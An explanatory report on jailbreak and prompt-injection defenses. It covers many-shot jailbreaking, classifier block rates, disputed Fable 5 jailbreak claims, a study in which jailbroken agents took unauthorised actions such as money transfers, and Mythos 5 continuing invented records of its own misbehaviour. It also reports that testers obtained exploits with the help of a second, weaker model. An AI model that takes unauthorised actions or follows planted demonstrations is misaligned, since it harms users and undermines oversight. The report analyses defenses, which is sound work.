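OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and detection that runs after the conversation. It has trained Astra to refuse more readily when an account appears high-risk. These layers could help against many-shot jailbreaking even when one attack succeeds, because repeated prompts containing dozens of harmful dialogues would stand out in a later review.

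Providers can add filters faster than they can retrain a model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, after a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, Anthropic introduced a classifier that blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. But if the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts, an attacker with 100 independent tries would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

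People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic rejected the claim. In outside tests of Fable 5.1, testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to obtain working exploits, and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was permitted work and the other ten consisted of requests that its policy allows individually. In four of those ten cases, the testers obtained an exploit with the help of a second, weaker model.

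Anthropic can reasonably say that Fable 5.1 alone did not produce a complete exploit, but someone measuring what an attacker can achieve with every available tool might still count the four cases as successes. Published success rates depend on such choices, which would also arise for a many-shot attack that extracts partial or ambiguous help.

### Agents with a long history

An agent's context fills up with tool results and a record of its past actions. This gives an attacker more places to put text, and means the agent's earlier behaviour might influence its later behaviour the way demonstrations in a prompt do.

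In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang and colleagues tested whether a safety reminder stops a jailbroken agent from taking an unauthorised action. They built 192 simulated office and technical tasks in 42 domains. Each task had a version that tempted the agent to take an unauthorised action, such as transferring money, and a matching version that permitted the same kind of action. They paused every version at two points, before the agent drafted its work and before it carried out the last step.

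From each point, the researchers continued the task with either the original jailbreak prompt or a harmless replacement in the history. They ran each continuation twice, once after a neutral reminder to review the remaining work and once after a reminder to consider safety and permissions as well. This gave 1,536 pairs of runs for each of eight open-weight agents, or 12,288 pairs in total, of which they analysed 12,148.

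The table shows three outcomes. "Unsafe both times" means the agent took the unauthorised action after each reminder. "Rescued" means it completed the legitimate task safely only after the safety reminder. "Harmless task lost" means it completed a permitted task after the neutral reminder but not after the safety reminder.

| Agent | Unsafe both times | Rescued | Harmless task lost |
|---|---|---|---|
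| Qwen3-14B | 85.7% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.9% | 14.6% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11.5% | 19.3% | 10.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 16.1% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.5% | 8.3% | 13.1% |

The safety reminder was unreliable. It almost never rescued risky tasks with Qwen3-14B, and with Mistral-Small-24B it spoiled 98 harmless tasks and rescued 63 risky ones. A low figure in the first column does not necessarily mean that the reminder worked, because the agent may have avoided the unauthorised action anyway or failed at the task for other reasons. The rescues also include cases in which the agent did nothing unsafe after the neutral reminder but failed to finish the task.

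Each of these percentages comes from about 768 pairs (192 tasks × two stopping points × two prompts). The rates must therefore combine runs that kept the jailbreak prompt with runs that replaced it, so they do not isolate the prompt's effect. For Qwen3-14B, the combined rate is so high that even if every run with the jailbreak prompt was unsafe, about 71% of those without it must have been unsafe too. Most of that agent's unauthorised actions evidently did not depend on keeping the jailbreak prompt.

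The experiment is also only a partial guide to many-shot jailbreaking. Wang and colleagues filled the agents' histories with authorised steps, so the agents had no earlier harmful actions to imitate. A history containing several forbidden transfers by the agent would be a closer parallel.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing than other recent Claude models to continue invented text in which it had supposedly begun to misbehave on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw the same tendency. Anthropic considered the tendency neither fully new nor actively dangerous, but it suggests that a false record of an agent's actions can influence what the agent does next.

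A third party could also put a long series of demonstrations in a web page or document that a model reads through a tool, although the published tests mainly concern hidden instructions. OpenAI reports that, on 1,810 prompt injections collected by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra with safeguards enabled and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

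Attack success rates can vary greatly with the setting and the attack, so a low rate in one test doesn't establish that the risk is low in another setting. Without additional safeguards, prompt injections against Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in Anthropic's coding test but 29.7% in its browser test. The coding test used an automated attacker trained against earlier models, while the browser test used attacks by professional testers.

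Testing the model alone would not have predicted how the protected system performed. In the browser test without safeguards, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had similar attack success rates, 29.7% and 31.5%. With the safeguards then in use, the rates were 6.5% and 0.5%. Anthropic then developed new safeguards that reduced the rate for Mythos 5 to zero on the same 129 scenarios. It keeps these scenarios out of training, but it designed the new safeguards after seeing how the old ones had failed, so new attacks would be a stronger test.
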